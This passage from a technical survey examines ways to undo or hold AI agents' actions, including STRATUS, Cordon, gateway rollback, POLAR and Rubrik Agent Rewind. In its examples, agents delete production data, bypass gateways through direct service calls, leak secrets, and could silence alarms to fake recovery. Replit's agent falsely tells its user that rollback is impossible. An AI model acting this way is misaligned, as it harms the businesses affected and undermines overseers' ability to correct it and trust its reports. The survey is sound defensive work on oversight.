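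Finally, the proof holds for any severity formula, even a useless one, so it protects people only if the formula includes the harms that matter.

### Tests with and without the undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which introduce faults into emulated cloud systems for an agent to repair. They used two OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3.3, and compared STRATUS with the agent that comes with each benchmark.

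| Agent | Model | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o mini | 7.7% | Not reported |
| STRATUS | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Benchmark's own agent | Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 5.7% |

Two other agents, ReAct and Flash, solved 23.1% and 38.5% of the AIOpsLab problems with GPT-4o. STRATUS was slower and more expensive, averaging 812 seconds and $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the benchmark's own agent. This was partly because STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the problems, with a limit of nine retries.

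To find out how much the undo contributed, the researchers removed parts of the GPT-4o version:

| Version | Solved in AIOpsLab | Solved in ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless the agent first returned the system to its original state, because a failed repair usually left the system in a state that the next attempt could not fix. On ITBench, the undo made no difference to the score. In eight problems, restarting the failing programs was enough, because the software that introduced the fault did not recognize the restarted copies. The agent could also correct many of its mistakes, such as a made-up name for a program file, without an undo.

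The evidence for undoing failed repairs therefore comes from 13 problems. The overall result also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied when raised. STRATUS scored 69.2% on AIOpsLab at a temperature of 0 but 46.2% at 0.4, the same score as the benchmark's own agent.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by several of the people who built STRATUS, tested it with newer models on 90 harder problems, including disk faults and several failures at once. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of them, the highest rate in the test. The researchers attribute this to undo and retry, but they did not rerun STRATUS without undo, and Claude Code, which is not specialized in cloud repair, reached 75.6% with the same model. With the weaker Kimi K2.5, STRATUS repaired only 40.4%, so undo doesn't make up for a model that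 cannot find the right repair.

All these tests were run on experimental systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of cloud reliability research, lists several other agents that companies use in production, but for STRATUS it cites only the benchmark results.

### When the measurement is wrong

An automatic trigger does harm if it keeps a bad repair or reverses a good one. If success is measured poorly, it can keep a repair that fixes nothing. In the eight ITBench problems, restarting the programs counted as a repair because the benchmark required only that the alert clear, but in a real system with a wrong setting the fault would return. Clark and colleagues therefore made SREGym check the state of the running system instead of its alerts.

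Components that appear healthy can be equally misleading. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service started with the wrong program file. Every component seemed to be running normally, yet 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS rejected the state only because it also sent test requests. After the agent corrected the file, all 120 requests in the next check succeeded.

Badly chosen weights can also hide damage. Suppose a repair to the shop's website clears six minor alerts but breaks the checkout, which violates one service agreement. If an alert has a weight of 1 and a violation a weight of 3, the severity falls from 6 to 3 and STRATUS keeps the repair. If the violation has a weight of 10 instead, the severity rises to 10 and STRATUS reverses the repair. An agent could also lower the severity by switching off an alarm, because silencing an alert reduces it as much as fixing the fault.

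If STRATUS checks a repair too early, it may undo one that works. In the hotel booking run, several programs were still failing when the agent finished its correct second repair, because Kubernetes had not yet restarted them. STRATUS waited 300 seconds, and the test requests then succeeded. Had it checked immediately, it would probably have undone the repair. Waiting longer prevents this error but leaves harmful repairs in place for longer, and some damage takes more than five minutes to appear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side effects that raise no alert may go undetected.

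Unrelated events can distort the comparison too. If customers overload the shop's website during a sound repair, the severity rises and the undo agent removes the repair. If another fault clears up during a repair, the improvement can hide damage the agent has done. And a repair to the alarm system may raise the severity by revealing existing faults.

SREGym tests agents with background noise, brief disturbances that clear up by themselves. Noise reduced STRATUS's repair rate from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed about the same, at 76.3%. The agents often mistook the first anomaly they found for the real fault, and STRATUS frequently ran out of time, so mistaken undos may not explain the drop.

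### Harm that raises no alarm

An automatic trigger for undoing suits cloud repair because a program can measure a service's health within minutes. The shop's $80 refund gives no such signal. The payment service works, the request succeeds and no alert appears, so the severity is 0 before and after the refund, and the refund stays. Only the complaint reveals the error, and the severity formula does not include complaints.

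If the shop waited for slower evidence, such as its monthly accounts, the transaction would stay open and hold the lock for a month, and no agent could make another repair in that time. Customer complaints are a poor substitute, since few people report receiving too much money.

Bias is harder still to measure. A single rejection rarely shows whether an agent that screens job applicants treats some group unfairly. That takes a comparison of many decisions, and by then the rejected applicants may have taken other jobs. A document leak may not affect the health of any service, and an undo could not recall the document.

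An alternative that requires no measure of harm is to check before an action whether it could be reversed. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that looks for a sequence of reversing actions in a hand-written list and refuses the call if it finds none good enough. This caution can prevent useful work. In simulated retail customer service, the check lowered the average task score for five of the six models tested. It also judges only reversibility, so it could approve a refund of the wrong amount if the list contained a reliable way to take the money back.

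## Cordon: holding outside effects until the task is checked

STRATUS and Planarian both let a change take effect and reverse it later if necessary. That doesn't work for an email, which the sender cannot recall. Cordon, which Chen, Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, holds a task's outside effects until it has checked the whole task, so an effect that fails the check never happens and doesn't need to be undone.

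### The semantic transaction

Cordon groups everything an agent does for one task into a unit called a semantic transaction, which has three phases:

1. Prepare: The agent works as usual while Cordon redirects its changes. Changes to local files go into a shadow copy of the workspace, where the agent can read them but the real files stay as they were. Payments, messages and other outside actions go into an outbox, a list of requests waiting to leave.
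2. Validate: Cordon checks everything the task has changed or prepared against a set of rules.
3. Commit or abort: If the task passes, Cordon copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the requests in the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both. If a rule calls for a person's approval, the action in question waits in the outbox.

Ordinary software already uses outboxes, where a program stores an outgoing message together with the change that prompted it and a separate process sends the message later. Each entry in Cordon's outbox also records the source of the content, the permission the action needs and an idempotency key. If Cordon crashes during the release, it doesn't resend a request unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

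The formal description of a transaction has five main elements:

| Element | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| W | Local writes | The report |
| D | Local deletions | None |
| E | Outside effects waiting in the outbox | The change to the order record, the refund and the email |
| G | Lineage, a graph linking each result to whatever the agent made from it | Links from the complaint to the refund amount and on to the email |
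| A | Authority, the permissions the agent has for this task | Permission to refund this order |

The task also has constraints, C. The transaction is valid, and may commit, only if W, D, E, G and A together satisfy them. Chen, Liu and colleagues list nine general constraints. For example, no path in G may lead from a secret to an unauthorized outside recipient, and the permissions in A may not exceed what the task needs. Some constraints apply to Cordon itself. For example, aborting a task must restore everything in W and D.

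Cordon builds the graph G from the tool results while the task runs, so G doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

### The refund with and without the error

Suppose the shop's agent reads the complaint correctly. Its report goes into the shadow copy. Its change to the order record waits in the outbox with the $40 refund and the email, because the record is in a remote database. Since no secret is leaving and the agent has permission to make the refund, Cordon puts the report in place and sends the three requests.

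If the agent misread the complaint and prepared an $80 refund, Cordon would send it. All nine general constraints would still hold, because they concern secrets, permissions and orderly release rather than whether the amount is correct.

To stop it, the shop has to add its own constraint. It could have a second model read the complaint, count the missing items and multiply by the price. If that model finds one missing lamp, the expected refund is $40 and the transaction fails. Cordon then discards the report and cancels the three requests. The customer is still waiting for a refund, but nobody has to recover $40 or send a correction. If the second model makes the same mistake as the first, the $80 still goes out.

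### What a check of the whole task can catch

In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating a fault reads some logs, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a message for the workplace chat service Slack. Each call is ordinary, but if the logs contain a password and the summary repeats it, the message would give the password to everyone in the channel. A filter that searches outgoing messages for passwords may miss one that the agent has split up or encoded. Cordon's graph still links the logs to the message through the summary, so Cordon can stop the message whatever its wording.

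The method depends on drawing the right links, but anything in the model's context may have shaped a message. A missing link could let the password leak, and an unnecessary one could block a harmless message.

Running a command on the shadow copy can reveal effects that aren't clear from the command's name. In another example, an agent looking into a checkout problem reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine. The command adds data to the configuration of SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. A check of the tool call alone would miss this, but Cordon finds the changed configuration file in the shadow copy and blocks the change.

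### Tests on harmful and ordinary tasks

Chen, Liu and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent would do harm, such as leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file or deleting many files at once. They ran the tasks in a commercial agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, all 45 harmful effects went through. Imitations of existing kinds of defence, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 beforehand, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before release.

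The comparison favours Cordon because the tasks contain the kinds of harm that its constraints describe, and because each imitated defence faced only some of the tasks. A company that combined several defences might stop more than 14. The perfect score is good evidence that the constraints work as designed, but it provides little information about mistakes such as the wrong refund.

Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on legitimate tasks. On a selection of tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On tasks from Terminal-Bench, which take place at a command line, it succeeded every time with or without Cordon.

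The researchers measured the added time on the 45 harmful tasks, under different policies for answering Cordon's approval requests:

| Policy | Average time per task | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Approve every request | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Reject every risky request | 23.6 seconds | 36 |
| Approve some, reject others | 31.1 seconds | 40 |

Rejecting was fastest because it ended the task early. The times include waiting for approval, but the decisions followed fixed policies, and a busy employee could take far longer than a few seconds.

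Cordon also restored local files more completely than Git in 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, mainly because they ignore files that Git does not track. Adding a cleanup command removed the extra files but did not restore changed file permissions, and the agent could resume its task in only 12 trials. With Cordon, no differences remained and the agent could resume in all 15.

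### ACID properties for agents

Databases have long offered four guarantees for transactions: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability (ACID). *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) redefines them for agents. Its definitions constrain the result of a task, not the steps, because an agent may take different steps each time.

An agent's harness cannot provide all of this alone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) analyses what the services behind an agent's tools would have to contribute. The table lists these requirements beside the four guarantees.

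| Property | Meaning for an agent | What an outside service may not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All required effects happen, or the system undoes or offsets those it can | A joint release with other services, or a way to offset an effect |
| Consistency | The result meets the task's conditions and fits the evidence | The price or outcome of an action before it happens |
| Isolation | Agents working at the same time do not disrupt one another | Control over who can see or change shared data |
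| Durability | Results, evidence and recovery data survive a failure | A lasting confirmation that the effect occurred |

Atomicity is the hardest to achieve across several services. When Cordon releases the shop's three requests, the payment may succeed and the change to the order record then fail. The shop would then have paid $40, but its record would still show two lamps delivered. To avoid this, every service would first have to guarantee that it can carry out its part and then wait for a common signal. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes another system that holds effects, points out that email servers and ordinary web services don't offer such a guarantee. Cordon can make its local changes all at once, but it has to track each outside request separately.

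Trofimov and Novikov illustrate the consistency problem with a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, an agent books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Holding both bookings would have helped only if the agent could get firm prices without booking. A check could then have added up the prices before the agent spent any money.

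Isolation ends once other people can observe an effect. If a supplier has started work on an agent's offer, withdrawing the offer does not undo that work.

Sun and colleagues also built a data-analysis agent on these principles. It works in short cycles and keeps each result only if it passes a check. Otherwise it removes the failed attempt from the workspace and the context. On 104 tasks involving about 1,700 data files, it scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same model, but took more than twice as many coding steps. On one group of tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and context. This is useful evidence for isolating failures, but it does not extend to payments or messages because the tasks only required analysing files.

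### Deciding which actions to hold

Cordon can hold an action only if somebody has identified it as an outside effect. Whoever connects a tool to Cordon has to list what the tool reads, what it changes and what effects it has.

Mistakes in this list can release effects that should have been held. Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task had failed or changed. None went out when the email tool was classified correctly, but 300 did when it was misclassified.

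Tool providers supply little of the necessary information. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that Planarian's proxy also uses. The protocol lets providers give a tool labels such as read-only or destructive, but 26% of the tools had no labels at all. No standard label indicates whether a service can hold an action, reverse it or confirm that it took place, so a shop has to find this out for each tool.

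### When the agent needs a real reply

While an effect waits in the outbox, the agent doesn't have its result. For an email, Atomix replies that the message is queued, which is usually enough for the agent to continue. For a hotel reservation, Atomix makes the booking immediately so that the agent receives a real confirmation, and cancels it if the task fails. This relies on compensation again, and the cancellation may carry a fee.

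In the shop, the email to the customer might need the refund's reference number, which does not exist until the payment service has processed the refund. A program could insert the number at release, as long as the agent doesn't need it to make a decision. The change to the order record is also delayed, so if the agent reads the record again before the release, it will find the old value and may try to correct it a second time.

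Some tasks consist mainly of such replies. An agent negotiating with a supplier cannot learn the supplier's answer without sending an offer. An agent repairing a cloud service has to change a setting and see whether the fault disappears. *CoAgent* notes that a live cluster of machines cannot be copied for this purpose, so the change has to take effect at once. STRATUS's method of acting first and undoing changes that fail suits these repairs better.

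A developer can also divide a long task into several transactions and release the effects of each before the next begins. The agent then gets its replies sooner, but each check covers less of the task.

### Stale proposals and reruns

The world can change while an effect is waiting. Suppose the correct $40 refund sits in the outbox for two hours until an employee can approve it. In the meantime the customer phones, and another employee refunds the $40 by hand. If the first employee then approves the waiting request, the customer receives the money twice, even though the request was right when the agent made it.

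Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes a rule for this situation. An agent's finished work counts only as a proposal. It comes with a list of the facts and policies it relied on, and of the versions of the model and tools that produced it. Just before release, a central service compares the list with the present state and responds in one of five ways:

- If nothing relevant has changed and the proposal passes the current check, the service places the action in an outbox.
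- If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal as stale. The agent receives the current information and does the work again.
- If the proposal is up to date but fails the check, the service sends it back for correction, blocks it or refers it to a person.
- If the service has already decided on the same action, it returns the earlier decision and does not carry out the action twice.
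- If the central service is unavailable, the action waits.

In the shop, the second refund changes the order's payment history, so the service rejects the pending $40 refund. The agent starts again, finds that the customer already has the money, and proposes only the correction to the record and an email.

Salas tried the method on one computer with recorded model outputs. After Salas withdrew a component that eight tasks depended on, the service rejected it in all eight and completed them with a replacement. Eight unaffected tasks continued with their original component. The test was too small to show how often a real company would need to rerun tasks.

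Reruns can waste a lot of work because an agent may already have been running for a long time. *CoAgent* reports a test with ten workloads in which several agents needed the same data. When the system discarded and restarted an agent's work after each conflict, there was almost one restart per trial. The agents used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as they did when working one after another, and took slightly longer. CoAgent instead notifies an agent of the change and lets it repair only the affected steps. With this method, the agents worked 1.4 times as fast as they did one after another and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

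Many changes don't matter at all. An employee may add a delivery note to the order while the refund is waiting, and the refund is still correct. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three ways of deciding whether to reject an action, using 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database:

| What causes a rejection | Harmless changes that led to a rejection |
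|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% |
| Any change to the record in question | 80% |
| A change that breaks a stated safety condition | 0% |

All three stopped every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. The third depends on someone having thought of the right conditions, and it missed all five dangers that the researchers added outside those conditions, such as an expired approval. Rejecting after any change to the record caught three of the five.

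When the service rejects a proposal, it also needs to give the agent the reason. In the same study, small open models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when they received only notice of a version change and a possibly outdated copy of the data. The figure fell to 1.6% when the notice named the failed condition and its current value. For the shop, "this order already has a $40 refund" would be a much better message than "version conflict".

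### Approvals that expire or become routine

Approvals can become stale too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the agent took. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Cordon ties each approval to one action, one recipient and a limited time. This directly addresses the first problem but only reduces the second, because the facts can change before the approval expires.

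Shorter time limits send more requests to the overloaded reviewers that Kaptein and colleagues warned about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not show how many bad ones people let through. Anthropic also reports that its auto mode, which lets Claude work longer without interruption, did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

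Cordon can show an employee the whole task instead of a single command, which makes careful review easier. But an employee who usually clicks "approve" could easily let the $80 refund through without opening the complaint.

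## Rollback at the gateway: a design for governing agents

If an employee approves the $80 refund and the payment goes out, the shop has to reverse it. The gateway is a natural place to do this because every tool call passes through it. Planarian's proxy works this way for SQL databases. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends the idea to all the agents in a company and the systems they use.

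### The point after which an action needs compensation

In Tallam's design, a central program decides what each agent may do, and four kinds of existing system enforce its decisions. These systems control network connections, credentials, the machines agents run on, and access to data. The central program and these four kinds of system make up the five planes.

The central program can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, when it retrieves information, when it selects a tool, when it generates the inputs for a call, when it sends the call, when it receives the result, and when the system completes the log entry. Sending the call matters most for rollback because it is the last point at which the program can stop an action before it has any outside effect. After that, the program needs a compensating action. A gateway sits at this point. Every harness makes the point available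 to other programs, but few let them inspect the plan.

At each point, the central program can pause the agent, refer the decision to a higher authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back, which is the only option that changes something that has already happened.

### The definition of rollback

Tallam defines rollback in terms of two states and a list of operations:

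| Element | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| σ | The present state | No lamps delivered, $80 paid, email sent |
| σ₀ | The checkpoint to return to | Two lamps delivered, nothing paid, no email |
| C | The outside operations completed since the checkpoint | Set the record to zero, pay $80, send the email |
| C⁻¹ | Their compensations, where these exist | Charge $80, set the record back to two |

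To roll back, the system runs C⁻¹ and returns the agent to σ₀. The design follows the saga pattern, so the system compensates for the latest operation first.

Tallam labels the result σ₀, but it equals σ₀ only if every operation in C has an exact inverse. In the shop, the customer still has the email, and the restored agent may send another.

Rollback also requires the harness to save the agent's state before each call, and every outside service to offer compensating actions. Tallam admits that the gap between the design and existing software is largest here, for three reasons:

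- Some effects have no compensation. Tallam would have companies classify actions in advance and require explicit permission for those they cannot offset, but concedes that this leaves the problem to whoever writes the policy.
- Saving the agent's state takes more storage and time as its context grows.
- Several agents may change the same data. Tallam adopts a database method that checks for conflicts, but does not specify how it would recognize conflicts between agents' actions.

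These gaps are serious because the design uses rollback in ordinary operation as well as in emergencies. To save time, a low-stakes action may go ahead before all four kinds of system confirm they can enforce the decision. If one of them later reports a failure, the central program rolls the action back. A company without reliable compensations would have to wait for every confirmation.

Tallam built a prototype of the central program, which typically reached a decision in 5 to 15 millionths of a second. The prototype simulates the agent and the systems around it, and Tallam reports no measurements of rollback.

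### What a gateway adds to an agent's own undo

An agent's own undo, such as Claude Code's rewind, generally covers one session, while a gateway covers every agent that connects through it. Suppose the complaints agent sets the lamp record to zero, and a second agent, which manages the shop's stock, reads the record and orders two replacement lamps. The gateway logs both agents' calls in sequence, so an employee investigating the refund can also find the unnecessary order.

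The gateway can also keep its log where the agents cannot change it. An intruder might still delete entries, so each new entry in Tallam's prototype includes a fingerprint of the previous one. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one entry, this revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log, where no later entry refers to the missing one, and a rollback starts with those entries. Regularly certifying the latest entry raised detection to 100%, but detecting a deletion doesn't restore the entry.

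Another advantage is that the gateway and the agent can have separate credentials. The complaints agent needs permission to pay refunds but not to charge customers, so it couldn't take back the $80 even if it noticed its mistake. The gateway can hold the permission to charge and use it only for compensations.

Finally, a gateway can pause an agent and run the compensations for its logged calls without the agent's cooperation. This works even when the agent is wrong about recovery, as Replit's agent was when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. But someone first has to notice that the refund was wrong.

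### What a gateway cannot see

A gateway can reverse only the calls it has recorded. Like Planarian's proxy, it would miss a deletion request that an agent sent directly to the service, as PocketOS's agent did.

Monitoring the operating system closes part of this gap. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, rates such monitoring as the hardest kind of control to bypass, because it observes every connection and file access by the agent's process. It could block all direct connections from the agent's machine to the payment service, but it doesn't capture what an action means, so it couldn't distinguish a correct refund from a wrong one. The specification therefore recommends it as a backstop for a gateway or similar control.

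The receiving service can also check requests. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on Kubernetes, deliberately puts overlapping checks in the gateway and the service. The gateway has more information about the agent's task, while the service's check applies to every request, whichever route it took.

The gateway still has no record of what happens inside the receiving service. When the agent changes the order record, the shop's database might automatically notify the warehouse. The gateway would log only the change to the order record, and restoring the old value would not recall the notice.

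### Complete interception

*Beyond Autonomy* (2026), which describes a gateway for company agents, calls bypassing it "architecturally impossible". In practice, this depends on who holds the credentials.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) states the condition explicitly as an assumption of complete interception. Every registered change to the company's records, and every registered action that commits the company to an outsider, must pass through the control layer "by credential topology, not convention". Credential topology here means that only a connector, not the agent, has a key to the payment service, and the connector must get permission from the control program before each consequential call. The service rejects any request the agent sends directly, so control doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction to use the gateway.

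This arrangement can also make up for coarse permissions. PocketOS could not create a Railway token limited to managing domains, but a gateway could have held the powerful token and forwarded only domain commands. The gateway has to check a call's inputs as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that a tool for setting the number of running copies of a program can shut the program down by setting the number to zero.

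Complete interception covers only registered actions, so the company has to list every way its records can change, including administrators' consoles, older programs and emergency access. Bhadane and colleagues' guarantee excludes any payment route or database edit outside the control layer, such as one made possible by a forgotten copy of a key.

Even a controller that intercepts every action needs rollback. Bhadane and colleagues ran their controller on 42 scripted cases, in which later events invalidated 15 approvals. In one case, an agent approves an insurance payment of $4,800, and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires a senior reviewer. The controller held 14 of the 15 affected actions before they went out. In the remaining case, the change came after the request had left but before the outside effect was complete, so the controller had to compensate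 for the action. The researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so these numbers don't show how often a real company would have to compensate for an action.

### Tool manifests

To reverse a call, the gateway needs a record of which action offsets it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends that every tool with a reversible effect offer a compensating action, and that this action be named in the agent's manifest, a machine-readable list of what the agent may use and do. An automatic circuit breaker, which halts an agent that overspends or makes too many errors, can then run the compensating action without waiting for an employee.

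The Model Context Protocol's standard labels do not name a compensating action. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes a shared format for such declarations, they also do not directly state who may order the reversal, what it costs or how long it remains possible. For the shop, a manifest with these details might contain:

| Tool | Compensation | Who may order it | Cost | Time limit |
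|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the order record | Write back the saved value | Any complaints employee | None | As long as the shop keeps the old value |
| Pay a refund | Cancel it, or charge the customer if the money has gone out | A manager | A possible card fee | Cancellation only while the refund is pending |
| Send an email | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The old value has to be available when the compensation runs, so *CoAgent* builds each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal will need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and contents. CoAgent discards these copies when the agent's session commits, so they would not help with an error found a month later.

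A gateway can also steer agents towards actions that are easier to undo. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests that the gateway should pair each tool that changes a system with one that only proposes the change. Another program applies accepted proposals and keeps a history of the settings, so somebody can restore an earlier version.

Manifests can be wrong. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a server can describe one tool and run another, and that the protocol gives the server no way to prove its description is true. A gateway can store a fingerprint of each description when somebody approves it to detect later edits, but the tool's behaviour could change while its description stays the same. The shop could test the compensation by paying a small refund to a test account and taking it back.

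Classifying actions requires judgment, because an action that a database can reverse may still have lasting effects on people. Darapaneni and colleagues would therefore make a governance body, not the developers, responsible for the classification.

### Inferring reversibility before the call

POLAR, the check by Kang and colleagues, uses a hand-written list to determine before each call whether it can be undone. Research on automated planning traditionally counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. POLAR replaces this yes-or-no test with a score from 0 to 1. Each entry in its list has a weight w of at most 1, which reflects the human author's confidence in that entry.

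| Entry in the list | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The tool can undo its own effect under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets the action at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Before a call that would change something, POLAR takes four steps:

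1. It rebuilds the present state from the database and the calls the agent has actually made.
2. It searches the list for a sequence of reversing actions.
3. It gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose the shop's list gives a confidence of 0.95 that a charge can offset a refund, with a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and POLAR allows the refund. With a loss of 0.20, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the refund. If the agent proposes the refund and an email together, both get the email's score of 0.

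Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service tasks in three fields, making 150 attempts per model in each field. They compared each model's average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the check.

| Field | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Telecommunications | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
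| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Only the weaker models improved on airline tasks. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. All six models are well behind today's leading ones, so the check might do more harm than good with a current agent.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility, since blocking almost every change by a weak agent seems to have worked about as well as judging what could be undone. In separate tests with one small model, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contains none. Rebooking a cancelled flight, for example, creates a new reservation with a new number. The restricted version therefore refused almost every change, yet it raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

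POLAR blocked 1,745 calls. In 910 cases it found no usable way to undo the call, and in 833 the list recorded an outside effect. Many of the blocked retail calls were returns and exchanges, which customers often want. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. POLAR never ran its reversing sequences, so the tests don't show how many would have worked.

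Wrongly approving a call is the more dangerous error. If the shop's list includes the charge that offsets a refund but omits the payment service's automatic email, POLAR will treat the refund as recoverable. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation before a call that can't be adequately undone, but they have no reliable comparison of its results.

### Rubrik's Agent Rewind

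Some companies already sell rollback for agents. Rubrik, a data-protection company, announced Agent Rewind in August 2025. Rubrik says the product records an agent's inputs, memory and tool calls in a log that nobody can alter, and can reverse the agent's changes to files, configurations, databases and code without undoing unrelated work. Rubrik's examples do not include payments or messages. The company describes how the product traces a change back to the prompt that caused it, but not how it finds later work that relied on the change.

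No independent test of these claims appears to be public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) relays statements from a company representative. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind* describes the features and reports Rubrik's claim that the product is the first of its kind.

Rubrik's example also supports its product less than it appears to. The company cites a deletion by Replit's agent as a catastrophe in which nobody could quickly reverse the specific change without restoring entire environments. This seems to be Lemkin's case, in which he recovered the database with Replit's built-in rollback, although that did restore the whole project.

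According to a Rubrik press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, only 30% of organizations have robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions. Rubrik sells a solution to this problem, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

### Who may order a rollback

Reversing an action can do as much harm as the action itself. If somebody mistakenly rolls back a correct $40 refund, the shop takes back money it owed the customer.

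Researchers disagree about what permission a rollback needs. In Tallam's design, a rule that permits an action under some condition also permits its compensation if the condition later becomes false. A rule that allows refunds for missing lamps would also let the shop take the money back if the lamp turns up. Bhadane and colleagues require a separate recovery policy, because undoing a completed action differs from refusing a proposed one.

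Tallam's rule is faster, which helps when the shop can cancel a refund only while it is pending. But charging a customer's card requires more care than paying a refund, and an employee trusted to pay refunds should not automatically be able to charge cards. A separate policy can make such distinctions. It could, for example, let the gateway restore an order record automatically but require approval from a manager to charge a card and from two people to restore a whole database.

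More people can be allowed to pause an agent, since a pause is easy to end. An employee who suspects an error can pause the complaints agent while a manager rereads the complaint. The agent should be able to request a rollback but not order one, because it may have misunderstood what happened, and an attacker who manipulated it could use rollbacks to remove legitimate changes.

Tallam's rollback restores the agent's earlier permissions along with its earlier state, so whoever orders the rollback also has to check what the agent is allowed to do afterwards. If the gateway narrowed the agent's permissions because of the error, it may have to narrow them again before the agent resumes.

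### Reversing a mistaken rollback

Compensations are new actions, so the gateway can log and reverse them too. If an employee mistakenly takes back a correct $40 refund, the gateway can pay it again. The customer's statement then shows three transactions, and the log should keep all three. In Tallam's design, a rollback after the system has completed a log entry requires a further compensating action.

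The gateway has to prepare for the possibility that a rollback is a mistake before it runs the compensations. For example, the compensation for adding an entry to the refunds table is to delete that entry. If the gateway doesn't save the entry first, it cannot restore it later. Hermes Agent takes the same precaution with files.

Some mistaken rollbacks are permanent. If the gateway cancels a correct flight booking and another passenger takes the last seat, booking again is impossible.

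### The danger of holding every credential

A gateway that can reverse every agent's actions needs credentials for all the services the agents use. It also needs permissions that the agents may lack, such as permission to charge customers. An intruder who takes control of the gateway can therefore do more damage than any single agent.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the system that controls a company's agents its highest-value target. They recommend that several people approve any change to its rules, that nobody be able to alter its log, and that administrators have access only when they need it. Rubrik likewise says it protects its recorded data with quorum authorization, which requires approval from more than one person.

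Tallam concedes that an attacker who controlled the central program would control every decision. The program always reaches the same decision from the same information, so an auditor can rerun the logged decisions and find any that don't match. This check works only if the attacker cannot also rewrite the log, and it reveals the intrusion only after the damage has begun.

Dividing the credentials reduces the risk. The part of the gateway that pays refunds does not need permission to charge customers. A separate program for compensations can hold that permission, ideally with the payment service limiting it to charges against earlier refunds, up to the amount refunded. With that limit, a thief who stole the credential could take back genuine refunds but could not charge other customers.

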